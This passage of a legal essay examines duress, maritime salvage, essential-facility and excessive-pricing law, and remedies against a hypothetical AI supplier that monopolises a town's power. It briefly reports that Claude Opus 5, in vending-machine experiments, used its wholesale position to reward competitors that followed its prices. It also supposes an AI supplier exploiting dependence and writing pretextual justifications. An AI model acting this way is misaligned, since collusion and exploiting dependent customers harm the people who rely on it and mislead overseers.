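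The buyers also said they had no duty to save the oil and could have filled their ships by catching whales. The court doubted they would have caught enough so late in the season, but it still awarded them generous salvage, the reward that maritime law gives to volunteers who rescue a ship or its cargo. They kept half the value of what they had saved and received payment for carrying the owners' half from Hawaii to New York.

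### A thousand pounds or no rope

In an English case from 1903, *The Port Caledonia and The Anna*, a tug captain refused to give a ship in danger a rope for less than £1,000, and the ship's captain agreed to pay. The court later reduced the payment drastically, and the UK Supreme Court cites the case as an example of relief from an extortionate bargain. English judges had done the same in 1876 for a captain whose 550 passengers were stranded on a rock in the Red Sea, cutting the price of their rescue from £4,000 to £1,800.

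Courts do not set aside a rescue contract merely because the rescued party was in danger, since almost everyone who needs rescuing is. *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard* (Lennox-King, 2007) takes its test from an 1891 case, which also requires the price to be exorbitant. In *Blackburn v. The Wellington*, an American court upheld the agreed price partly because the ship had other options. A second vessel was standing by, and the crew could have summoned tugs through a lighthouse. Another American court upheld a $20,000 towing contract in the 1890s, although witnesses said the rescuer had demanded "$20,000 or nothing". The price was about 14% of the value of the property saved, which the court considered high but not unfair enough to set the contract aside.

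The 1989 Salvage Convention, an international treaty, lets courts change or cancel a rescue contract if someone agreed to unfair terms under the influence of danger, or if the payment is far too large or too small for the service. Lennox-King notes that the rescuer need not have applied illegitimate pressure or even known about the danger.

### Cigarettes and plane tickets

Courts have been less sympathetic to businesses that depend on one supplier. C.T.N. ran cash-and-carry warehouses and bought cigarettes from Gallaher, the only English distributor of popular brands such as Silk Cut. In November 1986 Gallaher delivered £17,000 worth of cigarettes to the wrong C.T.N. warehouse, and robbers stole them before Gallaher could move them. Gallaher believed C.T.N. had to bear the loss, but C.T.N. refused to pay until Gallaher threatened to stop selling to it on credit.

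In *C.T.N. Cash and Carry Ltd v Gallaher Ltd* (1993), the Court of Appeal let Gallaher keep money that C.T.N. had paid but did not owe. The Times Travel judgment sets out Lord Justice Steyn's reasoning at length. He said that these were two trading companies dealing at arm's length, and that controlling monopolies was a matter for Parliament. Gallaher could refuse credit for any reason or none. Steyn also thought it "critically important" that Gallaher honestly believed C.T.N. owed it the money. He did not rule out lawful-act duress between businesses, but expected it to succeed only rarely.

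Times Travel, a travel agent in Birmingham, depended even more heavily on its supplier. Nearly all its business was selling tickets for Pakistan International Airlines, the only airline with direct flights between Britain and Pakistan. The airline's lawyer accepted that the agent had built its business this way without legal safeguards. Economists warn that being in this position leads to holdup.

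By 2012 the airline was in dispute with its British agents over unpaid commission. On 14 September it gave Times Travel notice that its contract would end on 31 October. Three days later it cut the agent's fortnightly supply of tickets from 300 to 60, which would soon have put it out of business. The contract allowed both steps. On 24 September the airline offered to restore the tickets under a new contract if Times Travel gave up its claims to past commission, and Times Travel signed. The airline had earlier refused to let one of the agent's directors take a draft away to get legal advice.

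The trial judge later found that the airline had owed Times Travel commission of 9%, a claim worth more than £1.2 million before deductions. He undid the new contract, but the Court of Appeal restored it, and all five Supreme Court judges upheld that decision. The airline had genuinely believed that it no longer owed the 9%. It had no good defence to a much smaller claim of about £57,000, but Times Travel had not proved that the airline acted in bad faith over that claim.

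### What if the supplier knows it is wrong?

The UK Supreme Court judges disagreed about what should happen if a supplier knows that its demand has no legal basis. Lord Burrows would have undone the contract if the airline had known it owed the commission. He called this a bad-faith demand, which means the supplier insists on a payment it knows it isn't owed, or makes the customer drop a claim it knows is valid. When the demand is to drop a claim, Burrows also required that the supplier had deliberately made the customer more vulnerable, as the airline did by cutting the tickets. He thought C.T.N. should also have won if Gallaher had known its bill was wrong.

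Lord Hodge, writing for the other four judges, held that this would not be enough. English law has no general rule that businesses must negotiate in good faith, and it lets monopolists use their bargaining power. He required worse conduct, such as that of shipowners who broke a contract to carry scrap metal to China. They promised their customer a replacement ship and full compensation, so the customer did not look for another ship. Once the customer had run out of time, they refused to provide the replacement unless it dropped its claim for damages.

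Suppose the AI supplier knows it owes the town 30 in damages for breaking last year's contract, but refuses to renew unless the town drops the claim. Hodge saw no difference in principle between demanding that a customer drop a claim and demanding money for a new contract. The supplier could instead pay the 30 and raise next year's price from 110 to 140. Burrows agreed that the higher price would stand, but thought dishonesty about an existing debt was different, because the town is already owed the 30 but has no right to next year's power until it signs a contract.

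| What the supplier does | Lord Hodge and the majority | Lord Burrows |
|---|---|---|
| Charges 200 for next year's power | Contract stands | Contract stands |
| Refuses to renew unless the town pays a bill that the supplier knows is false | Payment stands | Town gets its money back |
| Cuts deliveries, as the contract allows, until the town drops a claim that the supplier knows is valid | Agreement stands | Town can undo it |
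| Breaks the contract, misleads the town about replacement power, then supplies it only if the town drops a claim that the supplier knows is valid | Town can undo it | Town can undo it |

Each judge thought the other's test would make commercial contracts too uncertain. Burrows's test is easier to state, and it would stop a supplier from using its monopoly to escape debts it knows it owes. But a supplier with enough bargaining power could often recover the money through its next price. Neither test would help with the town's main complaint, the price of 200.

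### Why is rescue different?

Danger to life is only part of the explanation. In *Post v. Jones*, the court gave a business back the value of its oil, but Times Travel got no relief even though it was about to lose its whole livelihood.

Urgency explains more of the difference between rescue at sea and commercial supply. A ship's owner cannot arrange for rival rescuers to be near an unexpected wreck, but a business can often avoid relying on one supplier or negotiate a longer contract before it becomes dependent. Times Travel had only ten days between the notice and the new contract, but it had been selling the airline's tickets for six years.

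The US Supreme Court also described saving the cargo as a "public duty" that rescuers should not turn into "a traffic of profit". This duty has limits, because salvage rewards volunteers, and maritime courts do not condemn a rescuer merely for refusing to work except on its own terms. The law relies more on payment than on duty to encourage rescue. A successful rescuer can claim a reward without any contract, so people still have a reason to help even if a court cancels an extortionate price. Judges have long set these rewards based on the danger, the value saved, and the rescuer's skill, labour and time, but they have no comparable practice for pricing cigarettes or plane tickets.

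A more recent case involved a commercial contract made during a rescue. In 2011 the container ship Rena ran onto a reef off New Zealand and threatened to cause a major oil spill. Svitzer, the company handling the rescue, needed to remove the fuel before a storm arrived. Only one suitable tanker was available, and Svitzer hired it under protest for $200,000 a day. In *Svitzer Salvage v Z Energy Limited and Another*, Sullivan (2015) thinks the tanker was unlikely to have earned more than $30,000 a day under its existing long-term charter.

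The New Zealand High Court rejected Svitzer's claim of duress under contract law. Much of the pressure came from the storm and the authorities, and the tanker's owner had remained willing to negotiate. But the court left open whether the price could be reduced under salvage law. It wanted a full hearing first, partly because a hasty ruling might discourage professional rescuers from helping. So the same price could be acceptable under contract law but excessive under salvage law.

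### Power and medicine

An English court would probably treat the town more like Times Travel than like the Richmond. The town buys power every year, has time to look for alternatives, and objects to the price of a new contract. Salvage law would not apply, because it covers ships and other property in danger on water.

The comparison with rescue is stronger if a storm knocks out the town's usual supply, the hospital has a day's fuel left, and an AI supplier with spare capacity demands 200. A court that applied the principles of salvage could replace that price with a reasonable reward. Power from the supplier raises the town's payoff from −100 to 100, so a reward of half the value saved would be 100. That would leave the town with 0, which is below its baseline of 40. But a court might award much less, because this supplier would take little risk and do little extra work, whereas the whalers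 had carried the oil thousands of miles. If the supplier refused to sell at any price, salvage law would not help the town, because it sets the price of a rescue but does not force anyone to save property.

A patient buying medicine might have a better case than the town. Steyn stressed that C.T.N. was not a consumer. English courts can also undo unconscionable bargains, in which one side exploits another's poverty, ignorance or similar weakness to obtain oppressive terms, but unequal bargaining power alone is not enough. Almost all the English cases involve individuals with a weakness such as inexperience, confusion in old age or emotional strain. A patient who understands the price and pays it to stay alive doesn't fit that pattern well. Burrows thought even a company's very weak bargaining position might count as such a weakness, but Times Travel had not made that argument.

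### Good faith without a readable mind

Under Burrows's test, the town would have to prove what the supplier believed. A supplier that honestly thought the town owed it money would be acting in good faith, even if it despised the town.

If a company's AI system sends the bills and nobody checks them, it is unclear whose belief matters. The law treats the AI as property, so a court might look for a dishonest person and find none. Since the customer has to prove bad faith, the company could benefit from not checking the bills.

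Burrows's approach to evidence might help with an AI's demands, because a court could apply it without knowing how the system reached them. The more unreasonable a belief is, the more evidence a court should want before accepting that the supplier really held it. If the belief is manifestly unreasonable, the supplier may have to produce evidence that the belief was genuine.

An AI's records might make bad faith easier to prove. Hodge pointed out that businesses often pursue claims after lawyers give them a percentage chance of success. If the supplier's system had recorded a 2% chance that the town owed the money, the supplier would struggle to say it believed in the debt. At 40%, bad faith would be much less clear. A company that foresaw this problem could tell its system never to make such estimates.

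Hodge's approach depends more on conduct, such as broken promises and misleading assurances, which the town could often prove without knowing the supplier's motives. But it would not protect the town from a supplier that told no lies and waited for the generators to rust.

The Salvage Convention's test is better suited to an AI supplier whose motives nobody can establish, because a court would need to find only that the town agreed under the influence of danger and that the terms were unfair. However, legislators would have to create a similar rule for necessities on land before the town could benefit.

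## When does competition law force a monopolist to share an essential facility?

Competition law sometimes makes an unwilling supplier sell, which courts cannot do by undoing a contract made under duress or reducing the price of a rescue at sea. If a monopolist controls an essential facility, meaning an asset that rivals need to compete and cannot practically duplicate, a court or regulator may order the monopolist to let them use it. American courts have become very reluctant to give such orders, while in the European Union such orders have become easier to get. In June 2026 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, made Meta reopen WhatsApp to AI assistants that compete with its own.

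### Bridges, power lines and ski lifts

In the early twentieth century, about two dozen railways met at St. Louis, on the Mississippi. A group of them had bought both railway bridges, the ferry company that carried rail cars, and the city's terminals. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the US Supreme Court found that no railway could realistically enter or cross St. Louis without these facilities. It ordered the group to let other railways either join as co-owners on fair terms or use the facilities on terms as close as possible to the owners' own. The Court did not use the phrase "essential facility". The case also concerned competitors acting together, which antitrust law treats more strictly than one company acting alone.

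In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a single company. Otter Tail sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas, under franchises that lasted ten to twenty years. When a franchise ran out, some towns wanted to take over local distribution and buy their power wholesale. Otter Tail refused to sell them power or to carry it to them from other producers, though no other lines could carry it. The Court held, by four votes to three, that Otter Tail had illegally used its lines to protect its monopoly.

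The towns in that dispute won because they wanted to replace Otter Tail as the local distributor, which made them competitors. A town that was happy to remain a customer and objected only to the price would have had no such claim.

Lower courts turned these decisions into a general test. MCI, a long-distance telephone company, could not complete its calls without connecting to the local networks that its rival AT&T controlled. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a federal appeals court in Chicago said that a company in MCI's position has to prove four things:

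- A monopolist controls the essential facility.
- A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
- The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
- The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI met the test, because nobody could expect it to wire the country's homes a second time.

In *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands without deciding whether its rival's mountains were an essential facility. The rival owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the fourth. For years the two had sold a joint ticket to all four. The larger company then demanded that Highlands accept a lower fixed share of the revenue, and dropped the ticket when Highlands refused. It would not even sell Highlands its ordinary lift tickets at full price. Highlands' share of the market fell from about 20% to 11% in four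 years. The Court reasoned that a company that turns away paying customers may be giving up money now because it expects to gain later from a weaker rival.

### The Supreme Court's second thoughts

*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) made claims like these much harder to win. A 1996 law required Verizon to share its local telephone network in New York with competitors, but Verizon was slow to fill their orders. A law firm that bought phone service from one of those competitors sued under antitrust law. The Supreme Court rejected the claim and gave three reasons to be wary of forced sharing.

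One argument against forced sharing is that it weakens the incentive to invest. A company may not build a network if it will have to let rivals use it, and the rivals may not build their own if they can use someone else's. This is a good reason to let a new power plant earn a profit. The argument is weaker for the bridges at St. Louis, because the owners had bought facilities that already existed.

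Another reason is that a court ordering a company to share also has to set the price, the quantity and the other terms, and judges are poorly suited to act as "central planners". In *Terminal Railroad*, the court avoided some of this difficulty by ordering the owners to treat other railways as they treated themselves. That solution works only when there is another user whose terms the court can use for comparison. If the AI supplier sells only to the town, and the generators are gone, every price between 20 and 200 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and an equal-treatment rule does not help a judge choose one.

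The Court also feared that making competitors negotiate would help them collude. The vending-machine experiments lend this fear some support, since Claude Opus 5 used its position as a wholesaler to offer discounts to competitors that followed its retail prices. But a supplier and a hospital are not competitors, so they have no common prices to fix.

In *Trinko*, the US Supreme Court placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer limit of antitrust liability. It added that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need to accept or reject it. In its view, the doctrine has no role where a regulator can already compel a company to share. The Court also said that a monopolist that got its position lawfully may charge what it likes, because the chance to charge high prices, at least for a while, attracts skilful businesses to a market.

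Some lower courts still use the doctrine, but claimants rarely win. AliveCor, a medical technology company, made software that used an Apple Watch's heart-rate data to detect atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. Apple changed the algorithm that calculated the data and later stopped sharing the old version's results, which AliveCor needed for accurate detection. According to A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Defeat Of Heart Rate Data Monopolization Claims*, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Apple on 8 January 2026. The court held that the old data could not be essential because Apple competed in the same market without it, using its own program for detecting irregular rhythms. AliveCor argued that it could make only an inferior product from the data still available, but the court said Apple had no duty to give a competitor whatever data the competitor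 thought it needed.

This is a demanding test of what is essential. Apple designs the watch and its software, so its ability to manage without something is weak evidence that an outsider could too. The patients who might have benefited from AliveCor's software had no separate claim to the data either.

### Europe's test for refusing a rival

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. In an early case under this rule, Commercial Solvents controlled the supply of a chemical used to make the tuberculosis drug ethambutol. It stopped supplying Zoja, an Italian manufacturer of the drug, after deciding to make ethambutol itself. In 1974 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, agreed with the European Commission that this was an abuse.

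The Court set a stricter test in *Bronner* (1998). A small Austrian newspaper wanted to use the country's only nationwide home-delivery service for newspapers, which belonged to a much larger publisher. The Court said that refusing would be an abuse only under these conditions:

- The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access.
- The owner has no objective justification for it.
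- The service is indispensable, meaning that no actual or potential substitute exists.

The small newspaper lost its case because it could sell through the post, shops and kiosks. Being too small to afford its own delivery service was not enough, because it would have had to show that a second service could not cover its costs even for a newspaper as large as its rival.

The Court has since created several exceptions. *Bronner* does not apply when a dominant company grants access on unfair terms instead of refusing it, or when legislation already obliges the company to share. A duty to share therefore makes an antitrust case easier to bring in the EU, whereas in the US, under *Trinko*, a regulator's power to compel sharing is a reason for antitrust courts not to intervene.

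The widest exception comes from a dispute over Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make it work with the energy company Enel X's app for finding and booking charging points. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Enel X did not have to show that Android Auto was indispensable, because Google had developed the platform for other companies' apps. According to the competition scholar Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, the Court treated the access Google had already given others as evidence of that purpose. The owner of such a platform can still refuse access if it would threaten the platform's security or be technically impossible, and can ask for reasonable payment.

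How far these exceptions extend to energy is not settled. In April 2026, an adviser to the Court argued that *Bronner* could still apply to a gas pipeline built with public money if a different company had the duty to provide access. The Court has not yet decided the case.

### WhatsApp and its rival assistants

The Commission had its first chance to use the Android Auto judgment with WhatsApp. Companies exchange messages with WhatsApp users through Meta's WhatsApp for Business API. Meta opened the API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, and AI companies began using it to offer their assistants. Schrepel lists Luzia from April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot from autumn 2024, ChatGPT from December 2024 and Perplexity from April 2025. From November 2024, the AI companies paid nothing for their replies to users' questions.

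On 15 October 2025 Meta banned general-purpose AI assistants from the interface but kept its own. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones.

Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the ban while it investigated. The suspension was meant to cover the country's 37 million WhatsApp users, PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout* reports. Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed" and found another way to discourage its rivals. From 16 February 2026 it charged them €0.0572 for each reply to an Italian user, according to Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third party AI chatbots on WhatsApp*.

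The European Commission had opened its own investigation in December, and its *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) covered the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). On 4 March Meta replaced the ban there with a fee of €0.0490 to €0.1323 a message, depending on the country.

These small fees add up because chatbots send many messages. If a user gets ten replies a day, the assistant's developer would owe Meta about €15 to €40 a month for that user. An answer split into three messages would cost three times the fee. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). The published remarks do not include a calculation, but a developer that offers its assistant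 for free would struggle to recover such costs.

On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access, within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. It is an interim measure, a temporary order that the Commission can make if a company seems at first sight to be breaking the law and waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission worried that by the time it finished investigating Meta, users would have settled on Meta's assistant and rivals would have left the market. It had used its current power to make such orders only once before, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

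The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) outlines its reasoning. WhatsApp has probably been dominant among consumer messaging apps since at least January 2023. Meta built the interface for other companies and opened it to them, so the ban denied access to a platform designed for outside use. The fee had the same effect as the ban, so in the terms used for the town's power plant, it was a constructive refusal.

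The full decision, which the Commission published on 20 October, departs further from *Bronner*. Schrepel quotes its statement that "access does not need to be indispensable". AI companies can reach people through their own apps and websites, so they would probably have lost under *Bronner*, as the Austrian newspaper did. Under the new approach, the Commission had to find only that Meta's conduct was not normal competition and was capable of excluding rivals.

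In WhatsApp, a company's past dealings help to decide that the ordinary law on refusals to supply does not apply, which is new. Schrepel studied 108 decisions and judgments about access to dominant companies' resources, going back to Commercial Solvents. In earlier cases where a company cut off an existing customer, the Commission or the courts applied that law and treated the past dealings as one factor.

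The decision also rejects Meta's argument about investment because Meta had already chosen to build the interface and let others in. This resembles the economic case against holdup. Luzia had been building its service on WhatsApp for two and a half years when Meta changed the terms, and a new fee could capture the return on that work. But the decision's reasoning leaves out future investments, which the ruling may discourage. A company that expects to lose control of its prices once it invites others in may keep its next platform closed or charge for it from the start.

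### Meta's objections and appeal

Meta told the Commission that AI companies did not need WhatsApp, that their assistants strained its systems, and that it had restored access by charging a fee. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected all three arguments. In public, Meta complained that OpenAI and other huge companies would get a paid product for free, and called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

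That complaint has become stronger since June, when other businesses could also answer their customers' messages for free. Meta resumed charging businesses for such replies on 1 October, according to its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026). AI assistant providers still pay nothing in Europe, so OpenAI now gets better terms for its chatbot than a travel agent does. The order fixes an old price, and the longer it lasts, the more that price may differ from what other businesses pay. Schrepel notes that the Commission had never imposed a price of zero under Article 102, and that the decision leaves open what fee would be lawful.

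Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The appeal did not suspend the order, and in mid-October Meta's pricing page still listed access in the European Economic Area as free. The law firm Steptoe points to a precedent that favors Meta. In 2001 a court suspended interim measures against the data company IMS Health within a few months, because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning and did not think the harm was irreparable. The Commission later withdrew those measures.

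Steptoe also expects the main investigation to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants. Under the full decision, it does not depend on this. If the courts agree with Steptoe, Meta has a good chance of winning, since people can open ChatGPT without WhatsApp.

### Must AI companies share their models?

The WhatsApp case is about access to users. A similar argument can be made about the AI models that companies rent to build products, because a provider may cut off customers whose products compete with its own.

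Zapata Sevilla, in the 2024 article *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, expects this problem mainly with the most capable models that serve the general public. Few companies can afford to train them. If most developers adopt the same model, they may design their products around it and find it hard to switch. Smaller models face more competition, and good open models, which anyone can download and run, could make access orders unnecessary.

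Some scholars want the law to step in early. The legal scholar Inge Graef argues that regulators should make it easier for others to compete on top of an entrenched dominant company's platform, because a rival platform is unlikely to replace it. Hacker, Cordes and Rochon propose extending the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rulebook for the largest online platforms, to require access and fair treatment from providers of AI models. According to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*, the Commission already used the existing act in July 2026 to set binding rules on how Google must treat rival AI assistants on Android phones. Steptoe explains that the Commission could not use the act against Meta's ban because none of the act's listed duties covered it.

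Zapata Sevilla argues for a strict standard instead. Big technology companies may be monopolists in search or office software, but in AI they compete fiercely to win a new market, and they invest partly because they hope to profit from products built on their models. Critics reply that these companies have already earned enough from their monopolies to pay for the research. Zapata Sevilla answers that this calculation must also include their failures, such as Windows Phone and Google Plus. Zapata Sevilla also warns that access rules tend to grow, as they have during more than twenty years of telecommunications liberalisation.

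Under the strict standard, a court would focus on why the provider refused, and would find an abuse only if objective evidence left no explanation except a wish to exclude competitors. The model is *Aspen Skiing*, where the larger company gave up ticket sales for no obvious reason except to hurt its rival, Highlands. The standard would not rely on indispensability, which Zapata Sevilla accepts may be too demanding in digital markets, where nothing physically prevents someone from creating an alternative.

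Anthropic would probably have met this standard when it cut off Windsurf in 2025, because its shortage of computing power was an ordinary business reason. But almost any AI provider can say that computing power is scarce or that a customer poses a security risk, so a standard that accepts any plausible explanation might catch only careless companies. An AI supplier that wrote its own business justifications could easily meet such a standard, unless its records also contained the real reason.

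The Android Auto judgment, issued six months after the article, makes the strict approach harder to defend as a description of EU law. A model that a company rents to outside developers is, almost by definition, a platform built for others to use. A dominant provider may now find it difficult to withdraw access to such a model, even when customers have alternatives. No AI provider is clearly dominant yet, because several companies offer similar models.

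Safety concerns complicate any duty to share. The Android Auto ruling lets an owner refuse access that would endanger its platform. It is less clear whether that exception covers a model such as Mythos, since wider access would mostly endanger other people's computers. A workable access rule for AI would have to let providers refuse access because of danger to others, while preventing them from using that danger as a pretext.

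### The town as a customer

These rules would do little to help the town, even though its electricity is far more essential than WhatsApp. Suppose the town's generators are gone and it asks an American court to make the AI supplier sell it a year's power for less than 200. The supplier is a monopolist, the town cannot build another plant in time, and supplying the town is feasible. But the *MCI* test protects shut-out competitors, and the town wants to use the electricity, not sell it.

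The doctrine becomes useful if the town can buy power from another plant. Suppose a plant in the next valley would sell it power for 45, but the AI supplier owns the only line between them. The town would then be in much the same position as the towns in *Otter Tail*. After *Trinko*, though, a court might leave the dispute to federal regulators, who can now order utilities to carry other producers' power. Protecting the second plant's access to the line would also protect the hospital, but an order to share the line would not help if there were no second plant.

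How the supplier became a monopolist also matters under US law. If it bought the town's generators and scrapped them, it may have broken antitrust law, as Vyera did when it kept competitors away from Daraprim's ingredients. If it sold cheap power while the generators rusted, the town would have to argue that the low price was predatory. Under *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the town would need to show that the price was below the supplier's costs and that the supplier had a good chance of recovering the loss later. Our supplier charged 30 when its costs were 20, so it never sold at a loss. It could plan the town's dependence for seven years, then raise the price to 200, without breaking this rule.

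### When is a price unfair?

EU law fits the town's complaint better. Article 102 lists "unfair purchase or selling prices" as an abuse, and it applies to any dominant company, however it became dominant. The town would not have to be a competitor or prove that the supplier had destroyed its generators.

In *United Brands* (1978), the leading case on excessive pricing, the Court of Justice said that a price is excessive if it has no reasonable relation to the product's economic value. A regulator can test this by comparing the price with the cost of production and, if the gap is excessive, asking whether the price is unfair in itself or compared with competing products. The Commission lost on this point because it had not worked out what Chiquita bananas cost to produce.

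The town's supplier has costs of 20, so a price of 110 is five and a half times cost and a price of 200 is ten times. Both would probably fail the first step. At the second step, the supplier would argue that a year's power is worth 200 to the town, which would otherwise lose its hospital. If economic value means whatever a desperate buyer will pay, no price for a necessity can be excessive. England's Court of Appeal recognized this problem in *Attheraces v British Horseracing Board* (2007), a dispute over horse-racing data. It said that value cannot simply be what the product fetches, because the rule targets sellers that can distort the market. But it refused to treat every price well above cost as an abuse.

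A sudden price increase is easier to challenge than a price that has always been high. If the supplier charged 30 last year and its costs have not changed, it needs to explain why it now charges 200 for the same electricity. The rule still leaves unclear whether the limit is 40, 60 or 100. Courts dislike this uncertainty because someone has to choose the number, which is also the reason *Trinko* gave for avoiding forced sharing.

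The European rule has achieved most in medicine. The drug company Aspen raised the prices of six old cancer medicines, often by several hundred per cent. According to the Commission, Aspen threatened to withdraw the drugs when national authorities resisted. In 2021 it promised to cut its European prices by an average of 73% and keep them capped for ten years. It also guaranteed supply for the first five years, after which it must either continue or let another company take over. The town would want nearly the same terms, a lower price and a promise not to cut off the power.

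| What the AI supplier does | US antitrust law | EU competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to carry another plant's power over its line | May be illegal, but a court might leave it to regulators | May be illegal, more easily if the supplier built the line for others or has a legal duty to share it |
| Buys up and scraps the generators | May be illegal | May be illegal |
| Sells at 30 for seven years while the generators rust | Legal, because the price is above cost | Probably legal |
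| Then charges 200 | Legal | Illegal if the price is excessive and unfair |
| Stops selling and uses the power itself | Probably legal | Unclear, though a dominant company needs a good reason to cut off a regular customer |

The EU rule is slow to enforce, however. Aspen began raising its prices in 2012, and the Commission took until 2017 to open an investigation. In Britain, which applied the same rule at the time, the price of an epilepsy drug made by Pfizer rose by up to 2,600% in 2012. While patients continued to need the drug, the competition authority imposed fines in 2016, a tribunal set aside its finding of abuse in 2018, and the authority fined the companies again in 2022.

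The Commission moved much faster against Meta, issuing its order less than eight months after the ban. But it can issue such an order only where there is a risk of irreparable harm to competition. That test would be hard to meet in a town that has never had a second supplier, because there is little competition to harm, even if people will die when the electricity goes off. The town could ask a national court for an urgent injunction under Article 102, but the judge would have to set a temporary price before anyone had examined the supplier's costs.

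## What could stop an AI supplier from withholding necessities?

Competition law would help the town mainly if there were a second supplier to protect. Without one, the town needs either a law requiring the plant's owner to sell to it or a way to manage without the plant for a while. Governments have long used both remedies for electricity, gas and medicine.

### Making the supplier sell

The oldest remedy is a utility's duty to serve. A government gives one company the right to supply an area, and in return the company must connect everyone who asks, charge prices a regulator approves, and get permission before stopping service. Those prices usually let the company recover its costs plus a reasonable return. The town's plant costs 20 a year to run, so the regulated price might be 30, no matter how desperate the town is.

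California used an emergency version in 2001, after its power crisis. Under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Commission Extends California Price Mitigation Plan for Spot Markets to All Hours* (2001), power companies had to offer any output they had not already committed, except from hydroelectric plants. When the state's spare capacity fell below 7%, generators' bids had to reflect the current cost of gas plus a fixed amount for running the plant. At other times, the price ceiling was 85% of the highest hourly price in the most recent shortage. Sellers could ask to charge more if they proved higher costs. A seller that abused its position had to refund the overcharge and could lose the right to charge market prices.

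FERC's *Order on Rehearing of Monitoring and Mitigation Plan* (2001) attributes the fall in prices partly to the duty to offer power, but also to long-term contracts, cheaper gas and fewer breakdowns. The commission refused to tie every price to a plant's own costs because it thought this would discourage companies from building the new plants the West needed.

A price limit also has to cover every charge. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model a foreign monopolist that charges businesses a fixed fee for access to AI and another fee for using it. If a government caps one fee, the monopolist raises the other to make up the money. A regulator that capped the town's price per unit of electricity but ignored the connection charge might achieve nothing.

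A non-discrimination rule is easier for a regulator to apply, because the regulator only has to compare how a supplier treats its customers. English courts have imposed such a duty on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century, and American law later applied it to telephone companies. In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) propose extending it to companies that sell access to AI models. Their draft law would forbid unreasonable differences in price, speed or access between similar customers, including the provider's own products. It would also bar providers from favouring their affiliates when computing power is scarce, charging customers for switching to another model, or using a customer's private business information to compete with that customer.

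Ramzanali and Rajan say this rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. It might have, but Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join its largest rival was not similar to its other customers. The draft also lets providers obey other laws, so it would not have helped the customers who lost Fable 5 to a government order. Nor would it stop a monopolist from charging 200, as long as every town was charged the same.

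For medicines, a government can issue a compulsory licence, which lets another company make a patented drug without the owner's consent in return for a royalty. In 2012 India licensed the manufacturer Natco to make Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar. Bayer charged about 280,000 rupees for a month's treatment, and Natco had to charge less than 9,000. But drug companies have less reason to develop medicines for countries that do this, and they can also retaliate. After Thailand licensed one of Abbott's HIV drugs in 2007, the company withdrew its applications to sell several new medicines there.

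A licence helps only if a patent is the obstacle and someone else can make the product. Daraprim had no patent, and a licence would not have given Vyera's competitors the samples and ingredients they lacked. Permission to copy an AI model would also be useless without the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

Governments can also take over the supplier. In April 2022 Germany put Gazprom's German subsidiary, Gazprom Germania, under the control of the German network regulator. The subsidiary owned the country's largest gas store, which was almost empty. Russia then stopped delivering gas to the company, and Germany had to spend billions of euros on replacement gas because it controlled the storage and contracts but not the gas fields. A town that seized its power plant could face the same problem if the plant needed software running on someone else's computers.

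### Giving the buyer a fallback

A reserve gives customers time to find other supplies. In the same month, Germany passed a law requiring gas stores to be 90% full by each November. Russia stopped sending gas through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August, but the stores were full by mid-November and the country got through the winter without rationing. Filling them that summer meant buying gas at close to record prices, and gas customers paid a levy towards the cost. A reserve has to be outside the supplier's control, as Germany learned from its empty store. It also has to last until other supplies arrive, which is difficult for electricity.

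Older systems can last longer if people still know how to use them. In December 2015 hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, worked the switches by hand, and restored power within hours. They could do this because the switches still had manual controls and the companies still employed people who could operate them. A company that automates its substations to save on wages loses much of the saving if it keeps those crews.

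Buyers can also insist on a second supplier. When IBM chose an Intel processor for its personal computer in the early 1980s, it wanted another company to be able to make the chip, so Intel licensed the design to AMD. But Intel refused to share the design of its 386 processor, released in 1985, and AMD did not sell its own version until 1991. The arrangement protected buyers only for the generations of chips it covered. Using two suppliers also costs more, because each produces less and the buyer has to test both products.

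If the withheld resource is AI itself, customers might fall back on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and the developer cannot switch it off. By November 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models, including some from the open-weight developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, although Ramzanali and Rajan note that its default was still based on Claude.

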